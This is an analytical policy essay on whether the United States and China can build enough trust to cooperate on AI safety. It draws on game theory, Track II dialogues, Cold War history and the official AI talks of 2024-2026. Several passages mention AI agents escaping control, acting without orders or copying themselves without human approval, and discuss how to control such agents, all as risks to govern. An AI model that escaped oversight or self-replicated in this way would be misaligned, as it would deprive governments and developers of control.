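A shared method for testing whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case, because it is valuable but only partly safe. In April 2026, scientists from China and the West warned that the best models were outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. In their statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they asked the leading AI countries to develop their own ability to measure this danger.

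An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers give two groups of beginners the same laboratory tasks, using harmless organisms. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. If the first group completes 10 per cent of the steps and the second completes 35 per cent, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

Both countries would gain from a common method. An attacker anywhere could start an epidemic that reaches either of them, and using the same method would help each country judge the other's safety claims.

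Whether rivals would give away an advantage depends on what they share. A study's design reveals little about any particular model. But expert questions about real pathogens could show which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a technique for getting better answers from a model could improve a rival's system. The results would also be sensitive. If a model's result were 35 per cent, a rival could learn how far the model had got, and a thief could learn that it was worth stealing.

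The version with acceptable risk is therefore to share the study design, the harmless tasks and the level of uplift that should trigger restrictions. Each country would test its own models at home and keep its expert questions and exact scores secret. It might tell the other only whether a model had crossed the agreed level. Even that would reveal something, so a government might wait to report it until the restrictions were in place. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* expects a similar division, in which some tests are classified and scientists standardise others for open use.

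The formula from the one-round game shows how much this division could matter. In an invented example, if sharing the design risks a loss (k) of 0.1 and the gain from exploiting it (t) is 0.5, the minimum trust is about 17 per cent. If sharing the expert questions and their answers risks a loss of 2 and t stays the same, the minimum rises to 80 per cent.

If Beijing falsely reported that a model was safe, the United States would still have its own tests and defences. It could also download and test most leading Chinese models. China couldn't do the same with closed American models, so it would depend more on American honesty and might ask for something in return. A joint test of a closed model would meet that request, but it would expose much more than a report would.

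The two countries could also work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which attackers might use to build a pathogen. The April statement calls for this screening to be compulsory. Each country would benefit if suppliers in the other refused dangerous orders. Screening doesn't involve testing AI, and neither country would have to reveal what its models can do.

### What the unofficial dialogues have produced

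Much of this preparatory work takes place in unofficial Track II dialogues. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Foundations fund it. David Edelman, an American participant, says in *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) that it rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

Its best-known product is the glossary of paired definitions. More recent rounds have dealt with specific risks. In Dubai in November 2025, experts used scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks into levels and what to do about them (CISS, 2025). In Munich in February 2026, more than 40 people discussed loss of control, misuse by groups outside government, and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security (CISS, 2026).

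Some signs suggest that governments have used this work. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. This is the most direct evidence, but Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue, called that meeting "shambolic". The participants also emphasised human control of nuclear decisions, which Biden and Xi endorsed that November. In May 2026, three months after the Munich round, Bessent said official talks would deal with keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". None of this proves influence, because officials had their own reasons to worry about nuclear weapons and terrorists.

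The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the dialogues in October 2023, and five meetings had taken place by April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, including that AI should not help develop weapons of mass destruction or copy itself without human approval. The London meeting in April 2026 produced the statement on biological weapons. Participants also warned that groups with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and called for legally binding rules on testing models before release.

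These dialogues seem to have had more effect on Chinese institutions than on American policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Development and Safety Research Network partly to Chinese scientists' involvement in international discussions of AI risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Yao as one of the network's leaders. China's safety framework of September 2025 also mentions AI that copies itself, one of the dangers in the Beijing statement. The scientists may have helped to get it included, but many other researchers were giving the same warning by then.

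*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) only sets out research priorities, so it requires less of governments. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the first edition, and China Focus counts 88 signatories. That edition covered ways to assess risk, build safer systems and control them after release. The 2026 edition, with contributors from 13 countries, added ways for society to withstand failures and misuse, along with a separate report on AI agents.

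Governments have been directly involved in the Singapore work. Singapore organised it, and the 2026 contributors include staff of the EU's AI Office, of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and of a Chinese state research academy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei also took part, but the list of contributors includes no American government agency. The document describes agreement on research priorities as having "little to no competitive cost". That is plausible, because a list of unsolved problems gives away few secrets, but agreeing on one commits nobody to pay for the research.

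Other dialogues cover related subjects. A group convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations made joint recommendations on the digital economy to both governments in its *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Chinese and European experts held four meetings on AI and security in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

### Whether safety knowledge helps a rival build better AI

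Some methods for making AI safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it a better assistant. An American official could therefore reasonably refuse to help China with the next method of this kind.

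The objection is weaker for the subjects that Bucknall and colleagues favour. A way to confirm how much computing power went into a training run doesn't improve the model, and neither does a common form for reporting accidents. Researchers also publish many safety methods, so a Chinese company can often use them whether or not the governments cooperate.

Even when cooperation improves a rival's AI, it may be worthwhile if it prevents an accident that would affect other countries. Cooperation is hardest to justify on methods of controlling AI agents. A company that can keep its agents from escaping can also trust them with more valuable work, so the safety gain and the commercial gain may be impossible to separate. Governments could start by agreeing on what a controlled agent must not do and how to test it, and let each company find its own way to pass the test.

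### State ties in China and weak influence in the West

A Chinese researcher's ties to the state matter less when Western colleagues can check the researcher's claims. An American team can repeat an experiment or examine software without knowing who approved it in Beijing. It can't check a claim about an unreleased Chinese model in the same way, so it should give that claim less weight. China Focus suggests that Chinese institutions publish their research methods and allow outsiders to review how they are run.

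Close ties to the state can also be useful. A scientist who advises Chinese officials is better placed to warn them about biological weapons than one they ignore. The same scientist may also tell them what the Americans said, so American participants should share only what they are willing for the Chinese government to know.

American officials may not be paying attention to these dialogues. China Focus argues that the foundations and researchers behind them have little contact with the security think tanks that do most to shape Washington's policy. There is no arrangement for passing the glossary's definitions to NIST, the American standards agency. If Chinese participants make a concession that their government takes seriously, the Americans may be unable to offer anything similar.

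Hass and Edelman, who have both worked in government, reply that officials don't have time to explore every idea themselves. An unofficial group can do it for them, and officials can disown the result if it becomes embarrassing. This is a good argument for holding the dialogues, but there is no guarantee that anyone will read the results.

China Focus recommends recruiting more dialogue participants into government, having them brief policymakers, and linking the dialogues to NIST and TC260, the Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards. A shared definition of an AI incident would be a sensible place to start, since it reveals no secrets and both governments need one. If NIST and TC260 each adopted it, outsiders could check that officials in both countries were using the dialogues' work.

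## Whether small steps rebuild trust

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao expects trust to grow from small steps, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. Xiao also proposes exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, rehearsals of AI accidents, and channels for reporting incidents whose cause is unclear. Experts who did this work would get to know each other and become less uncertain about the other side. The essay appeared on 12 May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

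Four months later, Xiao wrote that progress in official talks depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". The steps therefore seem to need some of the trust they are supposed to produce. This can work if the first steps need less trust than the later ones. In the invented figures used earlier, exchanging warnings required 33 per cent confidence in the other side and comparing test methods required 50 per cent. A government with 35 per cent confidence in its rival could start exchanging warnings, but it would move on to comparing test methods only if what it learned about the rival's intentions raised its confidence to 50 per cent.

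### What a first step has to reveal

A step reveals good intentions only if a greedy government would probably not have taken it. For reassurance to work, Kydd requires that trustworthy states be more willing than others to take risks for cooperation. This condition usually holds because both kinds of state lose if a partner exploits them, but a greedy state that cooperates also gives up what it could have gained by exploiting its partner. Kydd calls such a step a "costly signal", though it is strictly a risky one, since the sender may lose nothing if the other side responds in kind.

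Suppose a government is 35 per cent sure its rival is security-seeking, and the rival warns it about an AI agent that has escaped. A security-seeking rival might send such a warning 90 per cent of the time, and a greedy one 85 per cent of the time, because it too fears retaliation for something it did not order. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the government's confidence only to 36 per cent. If the rival instead let foreign scientists test its best unreleased model, which a security-seeking rival might do 50 per cent of the time and a greedy one 10 per cent of the time, confidence would rise to 73 per cent.

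The main objection to relying on ordinary, self-interested cooperation is that a rival learns little from it, because a greedy government will also cooperate when it benefits. Repetition doesn't help much, because a government that sends one warning out of fear of retaliation will send the next for the same reason.

Small steps may still show whether a government can control its laboratories. If Beijing reported an accident and answered technical questions about it within hours, Washington would learn that Chinese officials could get information from the company involved. That would be useful even if it didn't change American beliefs about China's intentions.

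Friendly statements are even weaker evidence than profitable cooperation, because a greedy government can say that it wants peace as easily as a peaceful one can. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, lists steps by which each country could reassure the other and rates their political cost. For Washington, Freeman rates the cost of restating its commitment to a peaceful settlement over Taiwan as low and that of seeking an agreement on military AI as high. Freeman recommends starting with the low-cost steps, but most of these require little more than a statement by a leader, so by Kydd's reasoning they reveal the least about a government's intentions.

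Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that an adversary's statements can still change beliefs about its intentions, even though making them requires no sacrifice, when a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down. The threatened state may also build arms, find new allies or strike first. A hostile demand can provoke such a response, so a state has reason not to make such demands lightly. This reasoning supports believing threats more than it supports believing reassurances.

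### Finding a step of the right size

In Kydd's theory, governments first face a choice with limited stakes, then a more important one, such as whether to keep to a limit on AI. If the first choice matters too little, a greedy government will cooperate to exploit its partner later. If it matters too much, a security-seeking government won't risk cooperating.

The right size for the first step can be calculated from the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to explain the theory. A security-seeking government gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing while the other holds back. For a greedy government, these two values are swapped. Either type loses 1 if it holds back alone and gets 0 if both race. Let p be each government's confidence that the other is security-seeking, and let s be the importance of the first choice relative to the second.

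Suppose that only security-seeking governments are expected to take the first step. A greedy government that refuses it can expect 2ps from exploiting its partner, but it has then given itself away and gets nothing in the second round. If it pretends to be peaceful, it can expect ps − (1 − p)s now and 2p from exploiting its partner later. It will refuse when

2ps ≥ ps − (1 − p)s + 2p,

which simplifies to s ≥ 2p. A security-seeking government expects 2ps − (1 − p)s from taking the step and 2p from later cooperation. If it refuses, it expects ps now and nothing later. When p is below one half, it will take the step if

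s ≤ 2p / (1 − 2p).

| Confidence in the rival (p) | Smallest step a greedy government refuses | Largest step a security-seeking government risks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The table is consistent with this, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 5 per cent confidence, the first step would have to matter between 10 and 11 per cent as much as the later decision. No diplomat can measure a gesture's importance that precisely, and the rival might measure it differently.

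Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. A computer paired them at random and assigned each player either peaceful or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was peaceful, which was a third, a half or two thirds. They chose whether to cooperate, saw what their partner had done, guessed their partner's type and then chose again. The stakes of the first choice ranged from a fifth of those of the second to twice as large.

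Cooperation was indeed a better sign that a player was peaceful when more was at stake in the first choice. Peaceful players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated when the first choice was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating after a first choice of medium importance, as Kydd predicted.

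They cooperated much less often than he predicted, though. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated at best just over 40 per cent of the time, or 54 per cent when the chance of a peaceful partner was highest. When that chance was only a third, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even with middling stakes. Many players seem to have earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one set of conditions, a peaceful player who cooperated first could expect to earn 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for one who didn't. Players who refused to cooperate also learned less when their partner cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

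Students playing for cents may behave differently from officials responsible for a country's safety. Officials' greater experience might make them calculate better, but they also face bureaucracies and newspapers that punish misplaced trust more harshly than misplaced suspicion. The experiment makes it hard to assume that a well-chosen gesture will work.

### When neither side dares to go first

*The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors, argues that a state's domestic policies can reveal its international intentions without exposing it to exploitation by a rival, according to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

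McManus and her co-authors begin with a two-round game like Kydd's, but make both rounds equally important. Nobody takes the first step if initial trust is below a minimum, which would be 25 per cent with the payoffs in the table. As in the one-round game, a peaceful government may hold back because it thinks its rival is greedy, or because it thinks a peaceful rival is too suspicious to cooperate.

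A domestic reform is different because most of its benefits and costs don't depend on what the rival does. A government that frees political prisoners gets the results it wanted at home whether or not another country builds more missiles. The article calls this quality "independence". Suppose that a share b of a step's value is independent, and the rest depends on the rival as in the one-round game. A government that is certain of being exploited gets b − (1 − b)k from taking the step and bt from refusing. It should take the step when

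b ≥ k / (1 + k − t).

This is the formula for minimum trust with independence replacing confidence, so a government can make up for a lack of trust by choosing a step that its rival can hardly affect. In the article's main example, k is 0.9 and t is −0.1, which makes the threshold 45 per cent. The value of t is negative because the peaceful state would rather not exploit anyone.

A step that is independent enough can also be as large as the government likes, since the rival can do little to punish it. This goes against Xiao's advice to start small. Deeply distrustful governments might do better to begin with a major reform at home and leave modest joint projects for later.

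The reform is informative only if governments that want it are also more likely to want cooperation abroad. The reform need not be liberal. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. Park suppressed Communists and reorganised the economy while the United States waited to see what he would do. By the end of the year Kennedy had received him at the White House, and South Korea later sent troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam. Park had moved first without expecting an immediate return, which made sense because he was fairly confident that the United States would support an anti-Communist government.

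### Which AI laws would reassure a rival

Binding rules on a country's own laboratories are the obvious AI equivalent. A law that made companies report escaped agents would protect the country's citizens whatever its rival did, so it would be highly independent. But a government that wanted to dominate the world with AI would also want to know when its agents escaped, so the law would be good evidence of control without revealing much about the government's intentions.

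A law that stopped companies from training more capable models until outside experts had approved the previous ones would reveal more, because a government seeking dominance would hate it. It would also be much less independent, because the country with the law would fall behind if its rival carried on training. If k and t were both 0.5, a distrustful government would pass the law only if domestic benefits, such as fewer accidents, provided at least half of the law's value.

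The most promising laws lie between these two. One would apply civilian safety rules to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which a greedy government would want to exempt. Another would let a regulator publish its findings against the government's wishes. Even these laws would need careful interpretation, because a government can exempt its military without being greedy. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, though few people suspect the EU of planning to conquer other countries.

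So far the two governments have offered weaker evidence. Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and in July Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, as Xiao recounts. The American documents treat safety as part of national security, which a greedy government would also care about, and Xi's speech only proposed laws. MIRI, an American research institute, sees promising signals in Chinese policy and cites China's 2023 governance initiative and 2025 action plan. Both mainly state what China wants other countries to do in cooperation with it.

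A rival must also understand a law to be reassured by it. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus. Such meetings create little trust themselves, but they could help each side learn which rules the other enforces.

### Osgood's plan and the thaw of 1963

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a strategy for rivals who could not negotiate. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that the superpowers copied each other's hostile moves so quickly that they might copy peaceful ones too. The Soviet Union had recently freed two airmen from an American RB-47 aircraft, and Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights had stopped. Osgood thought these steps had made newspapers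 in both countries noticeably friendlier.

Osgood called the strategy GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, one side announces that it wants to reduce tensions, then makes one or more small conciliatory gestures while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the other side responds, the next gesture can be riskier. His suggestions included withdrawing from some foreign bases and changing the American early-warning system so that it also showed Moscow that no American attack was coming.

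The strategy's supporters pointed out that the arms race had begun without any agreement. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, Horowitz quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who asked whether one-sided steps towards peace could be as effective as one-sided steps towards war had been. Steps towards peace might be less effective, because a government puts itself in danger if it ignores a rival's new missiles but may be able to ignore a concession and still keep the benefit.

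Lindskold tested the plan in the laboratory in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), with 96 people each playing 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. For the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. For the next ten, it either continued this way or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation when the player exploited it. Players who met the conciliatory opponent cooperated more, even when they chose second and could exploit a concession they had already seen. The effect lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated.

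The result is encouraging for a government that has to move first. But the experiment combined an announcement, concessions and retaliation, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also measured how often people cooperated rather than what they believed. A player may cooperate with someone they don't trust at all if that person rewards cooperation and punishes cheating.

The closest real-world trial of small steps came in 1963. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange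 of concessions was slowing by the autumn, before Kennedy was assassinated in November.

The sequence largely matches what Osgood had hoped for, but neither side gave up much. Both continued testing underground, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The Soviet Union went on building long-range missiles for the rest of the decade. The thaw may also owe more to fear than to the gestures, since the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war eight months before Kennedy's speech. The events of 1963 are stronger evidence that small steps can reduce tension than that small steps create trust.

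### Gorbachev's reforms and Soviet weakness

Mikhail Gorbachev took far larger steps after he came to power in 1985. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and both accepted inspections on their territory. In his 2005 book, Kydd treats the treaty as the first important costly signal that Soviet intentions had changed.

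McManus and her co-authors think that American beliefs began to change earlier, in response to Gorbachev's reforms at home. In December 1986 he let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. Gorbachev also relaxed censorship, allowed some private business and let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in late 1987, journalists noticed that she gave his reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks. None of these reforms gave the West much opportunity to exploit the Soviet Union.

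An earlier gesture by Gorbachev supports part of this account. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, and he kept the halt going until February 1987. American officials dismissed it, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and was giving up too little to convince them. But the halt also counts against the article's basic model, in which a government as distrustful as Gorbachev's would not have taken such a step.

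When the two sides signed the missile treaty, it was still unclear whether the Soviet reforms would last. A senior Central Intelligence Agency analyst of the Soviet Union later said that sceptics could still expect a return to the old system until Gorbachev removed several conservatives from senior posts in September 1988, nine months after the signing. Washington could sign despite this doubt because the treaty included inspections.

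A rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was too weak to continue the Cold War. Its economy was stagnating, it spent a much larger share of its income on its armed forces than America did, and the price of the oil it exported collapsed in 1986. If any Soviet leader would have had to make cuts, the cuts were evidence of the state of the economy but told Americans little about Gorbachev's intentions. An American who believed this had reason to fear that Moscow only wanted time to recover before resuming the Cold War.

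Soviet weakness explains the military savings and the market reforms better than it explains Sakharov's release. It also does not easily explain why Gorbachev sent no troops when Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet army could still have intervened. Weakness probably created the pressure for change, and Gorbachev's choices showed the West what kind of leader was responding to that pressure.

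Neither the United States nor China is in a comparable position over AI, since both are investing heavily and can imagine winning. Among other differences, Freeman notes that the Cold War superpowers had reached rough military equality, had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis and were both suspicious of Mao's China. Without such pressures, a leader in Washington or Beijing would have less reason to take a step as large as Gorbachev's. But such a step would be more convincing, because the other side could not attribute it to poverty.

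### Climate talks and unanswered calls

Climate change was once the best example of the United States and China cooperating despite their quarrels. A joint announcement by Obama and Xi in 2014 helped prepare the Paris climate agreement a year later. An essay from Tsinghua University CISS still cites this work as proof that cooperation between them can have worldwide effects.

On 5 August 2022, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking with the United States and cancelled several military dialogues, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The visit had nothing to do with climate change, but Beijing showed its anger about Taiwan by stopping work that Washington valued.

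In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The United States saw the call as a way to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, while China treated it as something the Americans had to earn.

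Freeman observes that military hotlines are often among the first contacts to be disrupted when China is upset about Taiwan. Other countries besides the United States have had trouble with hotlines to China. In 2024 Philippine officials complained that Beijing did not answer theirs during disputes in the South China Sea.

Beijing has also used such contacts to repair relations. In November 2022 Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks, and a year later they agreed to resume military communication. Years of work on one subject had not protected it from a crisis over another, but since the contacts resumed, the interruptions do not show that cooperation is pointless.

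Beijing could easily close an AI incident channel in the same way, and it would be most tempted to do so during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two countries would most need the channel. If China answers calls in calm periods, that reveals very little about whether it would do so in a crisis. If it kept answering after an American arms sale to Taiwan, it would be giving up a familiar means of protest, and American officials would have some reason to trust it more. Washington could offer similar evidence by keeping the channel out of its own sanctions and trade disputes.

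### Whether trust spreads, and how to measure it

Trust gained on one subject should carry over to another only if the first reveals something that matters for the second. Cooperation on climate change may show that a government worries about floods and wants to sell solar panels, but it gives little evidence of whether the same government would secretly train a forbidden AI model. A government that repeatedly reports its own embarrassing AI accidents shows it is willing to share unwelcome facts, which would be relevant to joint testing and, to a lesser extent, to a limit verified by inspection.

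In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on space exploration, fishing, cultural exchanges and the monitoring of nuclear tests. These agreements do not by themselves show that trust spread from one subject to another. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West in general, which could have led to all of them. To show that trust spread, historians would need evidence that officials became willing to accept a risk on one subject because of what they had seen on another.

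Opinion surveys face a similar difficulty. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that people who consider AI good for society and support international cooperation place more trust in many institutions and countries, including rivals. These people may have been more trusting to begin with. The survey also covered members of the public rather than the officials who would negotiate.

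Yoder and Haynes' experiment suggests a better measure. They paid players for correctly guessing their partner's type and asked how confident the players were in the guess. They then calculated how much of a player's doubt a cooperative act had removed. If confidence rose from 40 to 55 per cent, for instance, the act had removed 15 of the 60 points of doubt, or a quarter.

Researchers could ask former officials in both countries similar questions, since some already take part in Track II dialogues. They might ask how likely Beijing is to warn Washington within a day if a Chinese AI agent attacks an American hospital, then repeat the question after the channel has been in use for a year. The question would have to be that specific, because officials might become more confident about warnings without otherwise changing their opinion of China. Governments could do the same privately with serving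 officials, whose answers would matter more.

Governments' behavior is another test of trust, provided that the stakes and the inspections stay the same. If American officials accept the kind of Chinese explanation for a break-in that they would have rejected a year earlier, and their investigators have no better evidence than before, trust has probably increased. If they accept it because Beijing has handed over the agent's records, they may simply be better informed.

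## The government talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva and New York, and their leaders discussed it in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. These talks offer a rough test of the claim that governments must trust each other before they can cooperate. If the claim is right, agreements should come after relations improve and stop when a serious quarrel begins. If a shared danger is enough for cooperation, agreements should follow alarming events and survive quarrels.

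### Geneva and Lima

Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists Chinese technical agencies in supporting roles: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency.

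The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs says the Americans wanted a specialised channel to manage the risks of AI. The Chinese seemed to treat AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, as climate change once had. If the Americans asked how Chinese laboratories test their models, the Chinese could therefore easily respond by talking about American chip controls. Afterwards, Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions.

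Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, as the two countries prepared to resume talks, Asia Society still described this as their only concrete understanding on AI.

Neither side had to give up much under the understanding. American nuclear policy already required human involvement in such decisions, and no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. The understanding also did not restrict the use of AI in the steps leading up to the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning might rely entirely on a computer's analysis of the radar data, and this would still count as a human decision.

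Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both ended with the change of government in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a republished newspaper report, quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found the team not particularly interested. The change of leaders is enough to explain why the talks lapsed, though distrust of China may have contributed to the team's indifference.

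### How the talks resumed

The same newspaper report attributes the revival to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Officials said alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Both leaders also wanted something to announce, so alarm may not have been the only motive.

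Trust between the two governments was low at the time. In April the White House had accused China of copying American AI models, and the accusation was likely to dampen the summit, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). David Edelman, the American participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the two governments "do not trust one another on these issues".

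AI agents then became a specific topic for the negotiators. Reports of agents acting without orders had increased over the summer, and Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before the visit. The American side proposed that the governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had told Reuters that the first meeting might produce agreement on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, but the announcements that followed did not include that definition.

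The American treasury secretary had replaced the White House and State Department officials who went to Geneva, and AI was now part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues. This arrangement meant that AI was discussed by senior officials who could settle matters quickly with their leaders, but it also made it easier for either side to delay work on AI over a tariff dispute.

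### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi's state visit to the United States lasted from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which described the agreement in mostly the same words.

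| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

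The sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated them together and left each government to choose the politically sensitive words. The difference in dates is minor. An October meeting would have fit only the American version, but a mid-November meeting would have fit the Chinese version and most readings of the American one.

The governments' different names for the technology could matter more. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of outcomes does not use the term. If an old fraud-detection program at a Chinese bank wrongly froze the accounts of thousands of American companies, Chinese officials would probably call this an AI incident, but an American official might doubt that such a simple program counts as super intelligence.

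Both governments soon tried to show that they had not conceded much. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing was moving towards the narrow American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, he restated China's preference for the United Nations and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

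China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is somewhat closer to a commitment than the written agreement's promise to exchange views, but it includes no specific action by either government.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

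Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

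The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent first described the rule as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the interview he spoke only of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the broader rule, but it might comply with the narrower one if a commander had approved the overall operation. The narrower rule would restrict either army very little, since neither is likely to let software start an invasion.

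The Chinese account of the meeting includes neither version. In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, published the day of the meeting, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention the armed forces. The disagreement over names also appears in the report, which uses the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when listing subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation, and the term for "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi.

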